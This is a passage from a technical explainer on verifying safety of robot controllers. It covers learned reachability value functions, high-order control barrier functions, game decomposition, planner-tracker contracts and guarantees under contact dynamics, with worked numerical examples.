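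The method also transferred to a physical model car. Feng and colleagues trained a safety filter on 20 simulated tracks. Its inputs were the car's motion and a 16,384-pixel overhead image of the nearby track. They then adapted the filter to smaller tracks and tested the car on a track not used in training. The car completed ten laps without a collision, at an average of 1.07 metres per second, while the unfiltered controller collided three times in its first lap. Motion capture supplied the car's position, and computation ran on a laptop. Ten laps are weak evidence about rare failures. If laps were independent, a failure rate of up to 26% per lap would be consistent with this result at 95% confidence.

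### Why the zero level is not a proof

The states where V is positive are safe if V is exact, but a network fitted to V can be positive at unsafe states. For example, when the braking robot from the previous game is moving at 10 metres per second and is 12.2 metres from the wall, its true value is −0.3 metres. A network with an error of half a metre could give 0.2 and classify the state as safe, even though the worst disturbance would push the robot into the wall.

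If engineers knew the learned value function's error never exceeded 0.5 metres, they could treat only states with a value above 0.5 as safe. But testing gives the average error over sampled states, not the largest error over all states.

A small error in the value can also cause a large error in the action. At 4 metres per second, the true value falls by 1 metre for each extra metre per second of speed, so the robot should brake. Suppose the network adds a ripple of 10 centimetres that repeats every 0.5 metres per second. The ripple's slope reaches about 1.26, which is enough to reverse the sign of the gradient and make the robot accelerate towards the wall. Feng and colleagues found ripples in the value function that the DeepReach-based solver learned for the gate problem.

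Average scores can hide such faults. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined two-dimensional slices of a 40-variable problem. The DeepReach-based solver had the best overall accuracy, and only 0.25% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe. Yet on 72% of the slices, its predicted boundary had the wrong number of curves. Those slices fill a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so they barely affected the averages.

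### Correcting the level statistically

One repair is to raise the threshold from zero to some level δ and test the states above it. Feng and colleagues use a procedure from *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), by Lin and Bansal. The procedure looks for a level where, with very high confidence, at most a chosen fraction of the states above it lead to failure.

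Feng and colleagues allow a failure rate of 1% and require a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. For a level chosen in advance, about 2,300 random starting states without a failure would be enough, because 0.99²³⁰⁰ is about 10⁻¹⁰. The number of state variables the robot has doesn't change this sample size, but it does affect whether any useful set passes.

For the ten-variable passage, verification certified 3.76% of the whole state space, out of the 4.99% the network classified as safe. For the 13-variable quadrotor, it certified 3.65% out of 3.73%. It could not certify any part of the sets learned by the competing methods.

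This gives a statistical contract for starting states drawn at random from the certified set, but a robot's other components don't choose states that way. A safety filter lets the robot move freely until it approaches the set's boundary, where a learned value function is least reliable. Li and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with six state variables that had to reach a target in adversarial wind. Among the starting states predicted to succeed, the quadrotor crashed from 44 of the 97 near the boundary and 27 of the other 825. A failure rate averaged over the whole set could therefore greatly understate the risk when the filter takes over.

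If the simulated disturbance comes from a learned policy, the test covers only that policy, and a stronger disturbance may exist within the permitted range.

### Checking an inequality

A worst-case proof does not require the exact value function. It is enough to find a smooth function W that satisfies two conditions at every state and time:

W ≤ q and ∂W/∂t + H ≥ 0,

where H now uses the gradient of W. The second condition means that the controller can always prevent W from falling. If W is positive at the start, it stays positive, and so does the margin q, which is at least as large.

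A value function with cautious errors can pass this check, but one with dangerous errors fails. For the braking robot, W = p − v²/6 underestimates the true value, p − v²/8. Under full braking and a full push, W changes at the rate −v + 4v/3 = v/3, so it passes. W = p − v²/10 overestimates the true value. It changes at the rate −v + 4v/5 = −v/5 under the same conditions, so it fails.

A network verifier could test both conditions by dividing the state space into boxes and bounding W and its gradient over each one. *TorchLean* checks Lyapunov functions in a similar way. But ten divisions per variable would give 10¹³ boxes for a 13-variable quadrotor, and even a more efficient division may leave too many. DeepReach, ISAACS, MADR and the gradient-free method don't include this check, so their results with nine or more variables don't show that the check scales. ISAACS avoids the problem by checking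 only the path ahead of the car, which has produced a robust guarantee for five variables.

### Contraction without a discount

Better training could reduce the errors that these checks have to catch. Reinforcement learning methods use a discount because the undiscounted safety update is not a contraction. A contraction always brings two candidate value functions closer together by at least some fixed factor, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting guess.

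Lee and colleagues obtain a contraction by approximating the equation with separate steps in time and along the motion. If these steps have lengths Δt and Δs, the update becomes

V(x, t) ← min{q(x), (1 − β)V(x, t + Δt) + β max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t)},

with β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). The solver works backwards from the deadline, so it already knows the value at t + Δt. If the steps are equal, β is 0.5, and each repetition at least halves the largest remaining error. Lee and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the true value function as both steps shrink to zero.

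The proof applies in any number of dimensions, but only to exact updates. A neural network fits each update imperfectly. For one time slice, a standard theorem limits the effect to

(ε + 2βδ)/(1 − β)²,

where δ is now the largest fitting error and ε is the largest loss from choosing imperfect actions. With β = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, the limit is 0.04. With β = 0.9, it is 1.8. Using this theorem as a safety proof would require a bound on δ over the whole state space, which training doesn't provide.

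The contraction method also has no disturbance player. In tests, 0.24% of the states it classified as safe for a 13-variable quadrotor were unsafe, as were 3.04% in a 40-variable problem. The DeepReach-based solver had lower error rates, 0.14% and 0.25%, but the contraction method reproduced the shape of the boundary better. In the 40-variable problem, it gave the wrong number of curves on 27% of the slices, compared with 72% for the DeepReach-based solver.

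### Safety in a hidden state

All these methods start from a known margin q, such as the distance to a pillar. But some robots have only camera images, and some failures, such as spilling a drink, have no simple formula. A world model is a network that compresses observations into a hidden state and predicts how that state changes after each action. A value function can be learned from these predictions, with another network classifying which hidden states are failures. Tabbara and colleagues cite Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy for safety filters of this general kind, in which the unsafe set depends on visual observations.

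Tabbara and colleagues' filter uses the hidden state of a model that processes camera images, language and the robot's position. A user can write an instruction such as "avoid the milk box", and one critic handles all the instructions. In 50 simulated scenes where a robot arm had to move a block, the filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but the task completion rate fell from 100% to 40%. When the arm had to wipe a surface, the collision rate fell from 84% to 72%.

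These results came from a critic trained using the simulator's true distances to define failure. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether existing vision-language models could recognize failures from images. The most accurate of the 11 models correctly identified 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the failures. If such a model defined the unsafe set, even a perfect solution to the game would permit many real failures.

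A worst-case contract for a hidden-state filter would have to assume that the hidden state captures everything relevant to safety, that its predicted changes are accurate within a known bound, and that the failure detector recognizes every real failure. No other component can readily guarantee these assumptions, because the numbers in the hidden state have no agreed physical meaning. The camera network has the same specification problem, but here it also affects the dynamics and the definition of danger.

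A statistical contract is possible if someone judges failures independently and counts them over complete runs with the filter active. For the block-moving task, 23 collisions in 50 scenes would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the collision rate in similar scenes is below about 60%.

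## Why do high-order dynamics strain a contract?

Value functions take a lot of computation, so engineers often build safety filters from a simpler inequality that software can check at each moment. The inequality works best when the control directly changes the quantity that must stay within safe limits. On most robots the control acts indirectly, as when a motor changes a force, the force changes a speed, and the speed changes the distance to a wall. A contract has to allow for the time this takes.

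### Counting derivatives

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines relative degree as the number of times one must differentiate a safety condition along the motion before the control appears. When a motor pushes a mass towards a wall, the safety condition is that the mass's distance p from the wall stays positive. The first derivative of p is minus the speed, which the motor can't change instantly. The second derivative is an acceleration, which the motor sets, so the relative degree is two.

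A quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways. If its thrust is fixed and its motors control only the torque, the chain has four steps:

- the sideways position changes at the sideways velocity;
- the velocity changes at a rate that depends on the tilt;
- the tilt changes at the rotation rate;
- the rotation rate changes at a rate that the torque sets.

The relative degree is therefore four. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) uses a ten-variable quadrotor model with the same kind of chain, but its control is a desired tilt angle instead of a torque.

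Some systems have no single relative degree. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the control has no effect in certain states. Thrust likewise changes a drone's sideways acceleration immediately when the drone is tilted, but has no sideways effect when it is level.

In Chen and colleagues' model, wind of up to 0.5 metres per second adds directly to the sideways velocity. The wind therefore appears in the first derivative of the position, while the control first appears in the fourth. By then, the condition also contains the first three derivatives of the wind speed. A contract that limits only the wind speed doesn't limit these derivatives, and a sudden gust has no finite derivative.

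### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b is zero or more in the states that engineers want to allow and negative in the rest. The filter requires

db/dt + kb ≥ 0,

where the gain k is positive. The margin b may shrink, but never faster than k times its current size, so it can approach zero without crossing it. At each step, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one that the robot's ordinary controller proposed.

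This works for a relative degree of one. If the degree is higher, the control doesn't appear in the inequality, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Xiao and Belta's solution is to repeat the construction. With constant gains, it is

ψ₀ = b, ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + k₁ψ₀, ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + k₂ψ₁,

and so on up to ψₘ, where m is the relative degree. The filter enforces ψₘ ≥ 0. This keeps ψₘ₋₁ from becoming negative, which keeps ψₘ₋₂ from becoming negative, and so on down to b. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes, the guarantee covers only states where all the functions from ψ₀ to ψₘ₋₁ start at zero or more. For the quadrotor, that means four conditions, which restrict its velocity, tilt and rotation as well as its position.

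### A wall ten metres away

Suppose a robot is p = 10 metres from a wall and approaching it at v = 8 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and nothing else pushes it. With b = p and both gains equal to 1,

ψ₁ = p − v = 2 and ψ₂ = a − 2v + p,

where a is the braking rate. The filter needs ψ₂ ≥ 0, so it demands braking of at least 2 × 8 − 10 = 6 m/s². The brakes can't supply this, so the filter has no permitted action. Yet full braking would stop the robot in 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 metres, well short of the wall.

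The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and it doesn't depend on how strong the brakes are. If the robot brakes fully anyway, the required deceleration falls to 5 m/s² after about 0.35 seconds and ψ₁ never becomes negative, but the barrier proof doesn't cover those 0.35 seconds.

Raising k₂ to 2 reduces the demand in this state to 4 m/s². But k₂ has no effect where p = v, because it multiplies ψ₁, which is zero there. At 8 metres and 8 metres per second, the demand is 8 m/s² for every value of k₂. At 12 metres and 12 metres per second, the starting conditions still hold, but the robot needs 14.4 metres to stop, so it will crash.

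Lowering k₁ to 0.5 solves the problem for a robot that never exceeds 10 metres per second, because the demand is then at most 0.5v. But the robot has to keep a distance of at least 2v, which is 20 metres at 10 metres per second (twice its stopping distance) and 4 metres at 2 metres per second (ten times its stopping distance).

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, choose gains systematically for linear systems. In one of their examples, the control is limited to 2, but the filter requires 2.6 in a state that satisfies all the starting conditions. They halve the first gain for two of the five constraints, which shrinks the set of permitted starting states. They then prove that the filter always has a solution if the final gain is at least 7/19. Their test also identifies conflicts that no final gain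 can remove, like the one at p = v.

A different barrier function avoids this problem. Let b = p − v²/10, the distance that would remain after full braking. Its first derivative contains the braking rate, so its relative degree is one, and full braking always satisfies the inequality. This function is the solution of the braking game without a disturbance. It accounts for the limited brakes, but finding such a function for a more complicated robot requires solving that robot's game.

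Several barriers can also conflict. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) simulates four drones that had to stay at least 10 metres apart and within 850 metres of assigned neighbours while one of them flew to a ship. Both gains were 1, and each drone could accelerate at up to 4 m/s² along each axis. When the ship was far away, the standard filter ran out of permitted actions after about 32 seconds in all 20 runs.

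Yang and He then measured how much room the best available action left for the tightest constraint, and compared nine candidate actions by predicting this margin half a second ahead. The drones began to adjust about a second earlier and completed all 20 runs. Looking one step ahead doesn't prove that a permitted action will exist later. The earlier failures show that contracts that use the same motors need to be checked together, even if the motors can satisfy each one alone.

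### Learned models and slow actuators

The recursion differentiates the model of the robot as well as the safety condition. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) adds a small neural network to a simple model to represent the forces the model omits. For a condition of relative degree r, the filter needs derivatives of the network up to order r − 1. Software can calculate these derivatives, but a proof also needs a bound on how far they are from the derivatives of the real forces.

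A small error can have very large derivatives. Suppose a network predicts a quadrotor's sideways acceleration to within 0.01 m/s², but the error rises and falls once every 10 centimetres. At 2 metres per second, the error oscillates 20 times per second. The fourth-order condition involves differentiating the acceleration twice, which multiplies the error by (2π × 20)², or about 15,800. The resulting error of 158 m/s⁴ is as large as the effect of an angular acceleration of 16 radians per second squared.

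Pan and colleagues' simulations used a relative degree of two. In one, an unknown force pulled the robot towards a forbidden sphere with a 3-metre radius. The robot spent 95.8% of the time inside the sphere with an ordinary high-order filter, but never entered it with a network trained beforehand. When the force alternated between pulling and pushing, the robot spent 68.5% of the time inside with the trained network and 44.7% with the ordinary filter. However, it went only about 16 centimetres deep with the network, compared with 51 with the filter. Pan and colleagues leave probabilistic guarantees to future work.

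Slow actuators raise the relative degree. Mousavi and colleagues include aileron and rudder lag in an aircraft model, which gives relative degrees of three for the roll rate, three for the sideslip angle and two for the sideways load. Each would be two lower if the control surfaces moved instantly.

If engineers leave such a lag out of the model, the proof applies to a robot that responds faster than the real one. Suppose the braking robot's force approaches the commanded value gradually, with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. It then needs 7.9 metres instead of 6.4 to stop from 8 metres per second. If its filter starts braking only 6.4 metres from the wall, the robot will hit the wall at almost 4 metres per second. Treating the lag as an ordinary disturbance doesn't help, because the difference between commanded and actual braking can briefly be the full 5 m/s², and no distance is safe against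 a disturbance that could cancel the braking entirely.

### Splitting the game

Solving the game for the full dynamics would account for the order, the lag and the actuator limits together, but there are too many variables to solve it on a grid. One compositional remedy is to split the game into smaller ones. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) shows that if the parts of a system don't influence each other, the solutions to the smaller games can be combined into the exact solution to the full game.

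Chen and colleagues extended this to parts that share variables. For a simple car with a position (x, y) and a heading, the x game uses x and the heading, and the y game uses y and the heading. Each game contains every variable that affects it, so neither needs an invented disturbance in place of a missing variable. On a grid with 251 points per dimension, the split reduced the computation from about 80 minutes to 30 seconds, and the results were indistinguishable.

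The ten-variable quadrotor model splits into four variables for each horizontal direction and two for height. With 100 grid points per dimension, this replaces 10²⁰ points with about 200 million. The split relies on the drone staying nearly level, so that tilting doesn't affect its height. A tilt of 10 degrees reduces vertical lift by only 1.5%, but one of 45 degrees reduces it by 29%. The contract therefore has to include a limit on tilt.

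Whether a split is exact depends on the shape of the unsafe region. To avoid a box-shaped obstacle, a drone only has to stay clear of it along one axis, so winning either small game is enough. The split is then exact for any given moment, even if the games share a control. If they share a disturbance, the split may count some safe states as unsafe. But if a drone has to avoid both a wall and the floor, and the games share a control, winning each game separately is again not enough.

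The calculation has to combine the small games moment by moment, because a drone may line up with the obstacle in x after one second and in y after two without ever hitting it. However, collecting the results for separate moments can miss some dangers. Suppose a robot must move towards a thin barrier 10 metres away at between 1 and 2 metres per second. It is certain to hit the barrier within ten seconds, but there is no single moment at which a collision is certain.

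For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues describe methods that analyse the parts separately and combine the results into an over-approximation of the unsafe states. Other work splits the task instead of the dynamics. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) notes that some of these splits fail when there is an adversary, but proves that they remain exact for two basic tasks with two objectives. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) covers tasks with several targets. Its result requires a monotonicity assumption, and the paper gives a counterexample that violates this assumption.

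### A planner above a tracker

The other remedy keeps the high-order dynamics out of the planning problem. In *FaSTrack* (2017), Herbert, Chen and colleagues let a planner work with a very simple model of the robot, while a tracking controller uses a realistic one. Two contracts connect them:

- Planner: the planned point never exceeds a speed s and stays more than E metres from every obstacle.
- Tracker: if the planned point never exceeds s and the disturbance stays within its limits, the robot stays within E metres of the point.

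Together, these keep the robot away from the obstacles. The planner's guarantee doesn't depend on the tracker, so the argument isn't circular. Engineers find E by solving a game in which the tracker chases the planned point and the planner tries to get away. They can do this before they know where the obstacles are.

For a robot on a straight track, the game has a simple solution. Suppose the robot can accelerate at 5 m/s² and a disturbance can take away 1 m/s² of this. If the planned point suddenly reverses, the robot and the point move apart at 2s. The robot needs (2s)²/(2 × 4) = s²/2 metres of relative movement to match the point's velocity again. By trailing the point by half this distance beforehand, it can limit the error to

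E = s²/4.

At 1 metre per second, E is 25 centimetres. At 2 metres per second it is 1 metre, so the planner has to reject any gap narrower than 2 metres plus the robot's width. To stay within the inspection drone's limit of 10 centimetres, the planned speed could be at most 0.63 metres per second. A real drone would need an even lower speed limit, because it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

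Herbert and colleagues demonstrated the method with a ten-variable quadrotor model that followed a three-dimensional path. In a later version of *FaSTrack* (2021), Chen, Herbert and colleagues used three planners, each with a different pair of planning and tracking models. The planner could also be a neural network, as long as ordinary software checks the speed and clearance of each path. The method is conservative because it assumes the planner might reverse at the worst possible moment, which a well-designed planner would rarely do.

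### Arms with many joints

A six-joint robot arm has 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. The joints are hard to treat separately because moving one changes the torque that the others need. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within its torque limits and without a collision, given the joint angles and the direction of motion. The training data come from optimal control problems, each solved to find this speed in one situation.

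| | Four moving joints | Five moving joints |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 8 | 10 |
| Training examples | 600,000 | 1.2 million |
| Time to generate them | about 10 hours | about 72 hours |
| Sampled states that failed the invariance test | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Sampled states that failed the weakest test | 0.02% | 0.071% |

The tests used 100,000 states near the boundary of each learned set, where failures are most likely. Some states failed, so neither set is a true invariant. Lunardi and colleagues prove that weaker conditions are enough for certain controllers that plan several steps ahead. The weakest condition allows the arm to leave the set, provided that whenever it can return in a certain number of steps, it can also choose to return later. A few states failed even this test, so the theorems don't apply to the learned sets and the evidence for safety is empirical.

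In 400 simulated reaching tasks with four moving joints, a controller that planned 15 steps ahead without a safe set failed almost 70% of the time. The best controller with a safe set failed less than 2% of the time when it planned 45 steps ahead and reduced the learned speed limits by more than 30%. A controller that always planned to stop by the end of its horizon never failed, but its tracking cost was more than 30% above the optimum, compared with 15 to 18% for the controllers with a safe set.

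Lunardi and colleagues also tested a real six-joint arm, which followed a hand-held box while avoiding nearby obstacles. They reused the five-joint network and required the sixth joint to be still whenever the plan entered the safe set. The arm violated no constraints. The full control loop missed its 10-millisecond deadline in 8% of cycles, although faster code could probably fix this. Because of friction in the joints, the controller planned from its own predictions instead of measured positions, so the test is weak evidence of how it would respond to a push.

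Other methods handle larger systems or are more rigorous. Lunardi and colleagues cite learned barrier functions for systems with up to 16 state variables, but these also lack formal guarantees. Another method they cite, by Holmes and others, computes reachable sets for each joint in advance and combines them during operation into conservative sets for the whole arm. Michaux and others extended it to arms with uncertain dynamics. The approach is closer to a compositional proof, but it relies on the arm's joints forming a chain from a fixed base.

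Lunardi and colleagues leave legged robots to future work. A legged robot has no fixed base and no motor that pushes its body directly. Its velocity also jumps whenever a foot lands, so the derivatives in the barrier recursion don't exist at that moment.

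## What can be guaranteed when a robot makes contact?

Many robots besides legged ones must touch things to do their work. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys tasks that require sustained, changing contact, such as inserting a peg, grinding a surface or turning an object in the hand. Safety in these tasks depends on forces as well as positions, and the equations for both change whenever two surfaces touch, slip or separate.

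### The rules of contact

Take two rigid surfaces that might touch. Let φ be the gap between them and λ the force with which they push each other apart. Three conditions describe the contact:

- φ ≥ 0: the surfaces can't overlap.
- λ ≥ 0: the surfaces can push but not pull.
- φλ = 0: no force acts across a gap.

The last is the complementarity condition, which makes at least one of the two quantities zero at any moment. (Magnets like the ones on the inspection drone's probe pull across a gap, so a model has to add their force separately.)

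Friction also limits the sideways force to at most μλ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. In three dimensions, the forces that satisfy this limit form a cone. If μ is 0.5, a probe that presses on a wall with 2 newtons can resist a sideways force of up to 1 newton. Under a larger force it slides, and friction opposes the sliding with the full 1 newton.

At each possible contact, the surfaces can therefore be apart, sticking or sliding. A hand with several fingers can easily have ten possible contacts, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 contact modes. A plan with 50 steps could in principle pass through more than 10²³⁸ sequences of modes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single smooth certificate, such as one control barrier function, often stops being valid when the mode changes, so a proof may need a different certificate for each mode.

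Impacts also magnify small differences. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) describes two almost identical blocks that each land on one corner. If one block's centre of mass is slightly left of the corner and the other's is slightly right, the blocks tip over in opposite directions.

The equations may also have more than one solution. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) models the friction on a box as a force in one direction minus a force in the other. A net force of 0.2 newtons could be 0.2 minus 0, or 0.3 minus 0.1. The box moves the same way in either case, but some contact models allow several motions from the same state, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover all of them.

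### A pusher that can't feel the block

*Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (Li and Chou, 2026) uses a pusher and a block on a line to show why contact is hard for planning software. In the model, a spring-like controller pulls the pusher towards a commanded position. The block has no momentum and moves only while something pushes it.

Suppose the controller's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, the block weighs 80 grams and each time step lasts 0.02 seconds. Each newton of contact force then moves the block forward by 5 millimetres per step and holds the pusher 5 millimetres short of its commanded position. If that position is 3 millimetres past the block's near side, the contact force is 0.3 newtons and the block moves 1.5 millimetres, but if it is 3 millimetres short of the block, the block doesn't move.

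Planning software often improves a plan by calculating the gradient, which is how much a small change in each command would change the result. While the pusher is short of the block, the gradient is zero, so the calculation doesn't favor moving the pusher closer. At the point of contact, the gradient jumps from 0 to 0.5. Reinforcement learning gets past the zero-gradient region because some of its random actions hit the block.

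Li and Chou instead smooth the contact by replacing φλ = 0 with φλ = κ, where κ is a small positive number. Suppose κ is 0.4 newton-millimetres. When the command is 3 millimetres short of the block, a force of 0.1 newtons acts across a gap of 4 millimetres in the smoothed model and moves the block 0.5 millimetres. A closer command produces a larger force, so the gradient is positive everywhere.

Their simulator calculates each step by solving a convex optimization problem with a single solution, which avoids the problem of multiple possible motions. It smooths contact with a penalty that grows as the surfaces approach each other. It can also calculate how the solution changes with the state, the command and κ.

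But the force across the gap is an artefact of the smoothing. If the pusher's command always stays 3 millimetres short of the block, the block in the smoothed model moves 5 centimetres in 100 steps, while a real block would not move. A planner that uses the smoothed model may rely on this false motion.

### A one-sided error

Li and Chou's first theorem limits the error that smoothing causes in a single step. If f₀ is the next state without smoothing and f_κ is the next state with it, then

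f₀ = f_κ − P⁻¹ Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ (∂λᵢ/∂κ) κwᵢ, with every wᵢ between 1 and 2.

The derivative ∂λᵢ/∂κ shows how quickly the force at contact i grows with the smoothing. The matrix Jᵢᵀ converts this into forces on the robot's joints and the object, and P⁻¹ converts those forces into movement.

In the pusher example, κ∂λ/∂κ is 0.08 newtons when the command is 3 millimetres short. According to the theorem, the smoothed force is then too high by between 0.08 and 0.16 newtons. The smoothed force is 0.1 newtons and the true force is zero, so the actual error is 0.1 newtons. The theorem's range means that the smoothed block has moved between 0.4 and 0.8 millimetres too far. Since it moved 0.5 millimetres, the real block must be between 0.3 millimetres behind its starting point and 0.1 millimetres ahead of it, according to the bound.

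The limits of 1 and 2 come from how the error grows as κ increases from zero. It grows fastest at first, so the total error is at least κ times the final rate of growth. The total is at most twice that amount. It reaches this limit when the command is exactly at the block's surface, because the error then grows in proportion to √κ.

The error always has the same sign because smoothing only adds to the push. Li and Chou considered removing this bias by planning with the middle of the range, where w is 1.5. But that model's gradient is zero or negative for some commands, so it could lead the planner away from the block.

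### From the bound to a tube

The second theorem treats w as a disturbance that can take any value in its range at each step. The planner chooses a sequence of commands vₖ, which would produce the states zₖ in the smoothed model, together with a feedback policy:

uₖ = vₖ + Σⱼ Kₖⱼ(xⱼ − zⱼ), for j from 0 to k.

The robot corrects each planned command by adding a weighted sum of all the deviations so far, so its controller is affine rather than a neural network.

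After linearization around the plan, the deviation at every step is a weighted sum of the values of w. The range of possible states therefore has an explicit formula, and the ranges for successive steps form a reachable tube. If a constraint depends on w through the weights aᵢ, its worst case is

1.5 Σᵢ aᵢ + 0.5 Σᵢ |aᵢ|.

The first term is the average bias and the second is the remaining uncertainty. The planner adds this worst case to every constraint, such as a joint limit or the edge of a table. It optimizes the commands and feedback together, with a penalty for wide tubes, and linearizes again after each improvement.

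The pusher example shows the benefit of bounding the smoothing error. An earlier method, the contact trust region, also plans with smoothed dynamics. It restricts changes to the plan so that the estimated contact forces stay inside the friction cone, but it doesn't bound the smoothing error. Its plan relies partly on force that the smoothed model applies across a gap, so the real block stops short of the goal. Li and Chou's planner moves the block past the goal in the smoothed model, and the real block reaches the goal.

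### Buckets and a cube

Li and Chou compared the two methods on 1,000 simulated tasks in which two robot arms had to move and turn a bucket. The contact trust region violated a constraint in 3.1% of runs because the arms collided or the bucket fell off the table. Li and Chou's method violated no constraints. When both methods replanned during the task, the violation rate was 1.2% for the contact trust region and 0.0% for Li and Chou's method.

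The comparison left out tasks that either method judged infeasible. If the trials were independent, no violations in 1,000 trials would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. The bucket ended an average of 14.5 centimetres from its target, only slightly closer than the 15.2 centimetres for the earlier method, so keeping within the constraints did not mean completing the task. Planning took about a minute and a half with either method.

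In the largest test, a robot hand with 16 joints turned a cube by 90 degrees. The joints and the cube's six coordinates make 22 state variables. Finding a policy for this one-second movement took 610 seconds. The cube ended 9 millimetres and 2.2 degrees from the goal, and its path stayed inside the tube.

Li and Chou avoid the heavy computation a grid requires by analysing the neighbourhood of one plan from one known starting state. Their result is therefore narrower than the solution to a differential game. If the cube starts in a different position, the robot needs a new plan and a new tube.

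### What "certified" covers

The word "certified" in the paper's title applies to constraints under the unsmoothed contact model, and several conditions limit it even there.

The model assumes motion slow enough to neglect velocities, which is reasonable for a careful push but excludes hard impacts and thrown objects. It also assumes that contact occurs only between the robot and the objects it moves, which rules out many uses of tools. Mass, friction and shape must be known, because the tube doesn't account for errors in them.

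The first theorem also requires that a force at one contact not affect the gap at another. Two fingers squeezing the same object break this condition, since a push from one moves the object towards the other. Li and Chou checked the bound numerically for the bucket task and found that it held whenever each contact's effect on itself was large enough compared with its effects on the others. Their experiments were well above this threshold, but the check covers only one task and does not prove the bound for others.

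The published tubes also omit the error from linearizing the motion around the plan. Li and Chou note that existing methods can bound this error and widen the tube to cover it. This would make the tube sound in this respect, but a much wider tube might leave the planner without a feasible plan.

The direction of a contact force changes abruptly at the corner of a box, which makes the gradients unstable. Smoothing the shapes of objects helps with this, but the bound doesn't account for this second kind of smoothing. Without it, a simulated box stayed in its tube but ended farther from the goal than it started. With it, the box ended 9 millimetres from the goal but left the tube because of the gap in the bound. Li and Chou observed only a small, constant offset, which a further bound might cover.

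In tests of the bucket policy on two real arms, the bucket stayed largely inside the tube, apart from noise in its measured position. The tubes are good evidence that the method accounts for the main smoothing error, but they are not yet worst-case guarantees for these tasks, because neither the contact condition nor the linearization meets the requirements of a proof.

### Neural controllers as contact problems

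Aydinoglu and colleagues prove a result for controllers that are neural networks. They use the fact that a ReLU unit obeys the same kind of rule as a contact. For an input x, the output λ = max(0, x) is the only number that satisfies

λ ≥ 0, λ − x ≥ 0 and λ(λ − x) = 0.

A ReLU network is therefore a list of complementarity conditions, one for each unit. Adding these to the conditions for the physical contacts gives a single complementarity system that describes both the robot and its controller.

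Aydinoglu and colleagues try to prove stability by searching for a Lyapunov function that is quadratic in the state and all the λ values together. Because the λ values change with the contacts and the units, the function can have a different shape in each mode without the software having to list the modes. With 20 units and two contacts, that list would have about four million on/off combinations. The search becomes a set of matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve.

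In one example, a cart balances a pole between two soft walls. The software took 1.7 seconds to prove that a network with 20 units stabilizes the linearized model from every starting state. For the box with friction, it proved only that the box approaches a small region around the target, because friction can hold the box slightly away from the target itself. The friction force is not unique, but this proof covers all the possible forces.

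A Lyapunov function can establish safety as well as stability. The states where its value is below a given level form an invariant set, which the system cannot leave once inside. If that set contains no unsafe states, it could serve as a contract with no time limit, within a discrete-time model whose equations are linear apart from the contacts.

The main obstacle is memory. On a computer with 8 gigabytes, the software took 195 seconds for 60 units and ran out of memory at 100. With 16 gigabytes, it handled 100 units in 23 minutes but failed at 140. The collision-avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units.

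### Learning the contact model

If the mass or friction is unknown, a network could learn the motion from data. Parmar and colleagues tested how well this works by simulating a 10-centimetre cube tumbling onto the ground. They varied only the contact stiffness and tuned the networks separately for each stiffness.

When predicting about a third of a second ahead, networks trained on 5,000 tumbles of a cube with the stiffest contact did worse than networks trained on 50 tumbles with the softest. Stiff contact is harder to predict in any case, because small measurement errors have larger effects, but this explained only about half of the training error. Even the stiffest setting let the cube sink 12 millimetres into the ground, so it was much softer than most real objects.

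According to Parmar and colleagues, the difficulty arises because standard training biases networks towards smooth functions, while an impact is almost a jump. When the bouncing ball first lands, its velocity changes from 14 metres per second downwards to 7 upwards. A model that predicts the impact one millisecond late is wrong by 21 metres per second during that millisecond. If a contract bounded the error at every moment, the bound would have to be at least that large, which would make it useless for most purposes.

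One remedy is to learn the surfaces instead of the motion. Parmar and colleagues point to their earlier method, ContactNets, which uses networks to represent shapes and friction inside a physics simulator. The networks can be smooth functions because the simulator's contact rules produce the jump. The method requires considerable knowledge of the system and covers only dry friction and impacts without bounce.

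Learned value functions have a related problem before contact. Giammarino, Manganaris and Qureshi (2026), in *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics*, examine networks that estimate the remaining cost of reaching a goal. Some training methods use a simplified Hamilton-Jacobi equation that fixes the total slope of this estimate over all the state variables. Before a robot touches an object, it can change its own position but not the object's. In the simplest case, the slope along the robot's position already equals the fixed total, so the estimated cost cannot depend on the object's position, even though moving the object may be the entire task.

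Giammarino and colleagues fix this by constraining the slope only along directions in which the system moved in the recorded data. In their tests, this improved learning for contact-rich manipulation. The method removes one source of error from a learned value function but doesn't provide the error bound needed for a proof.

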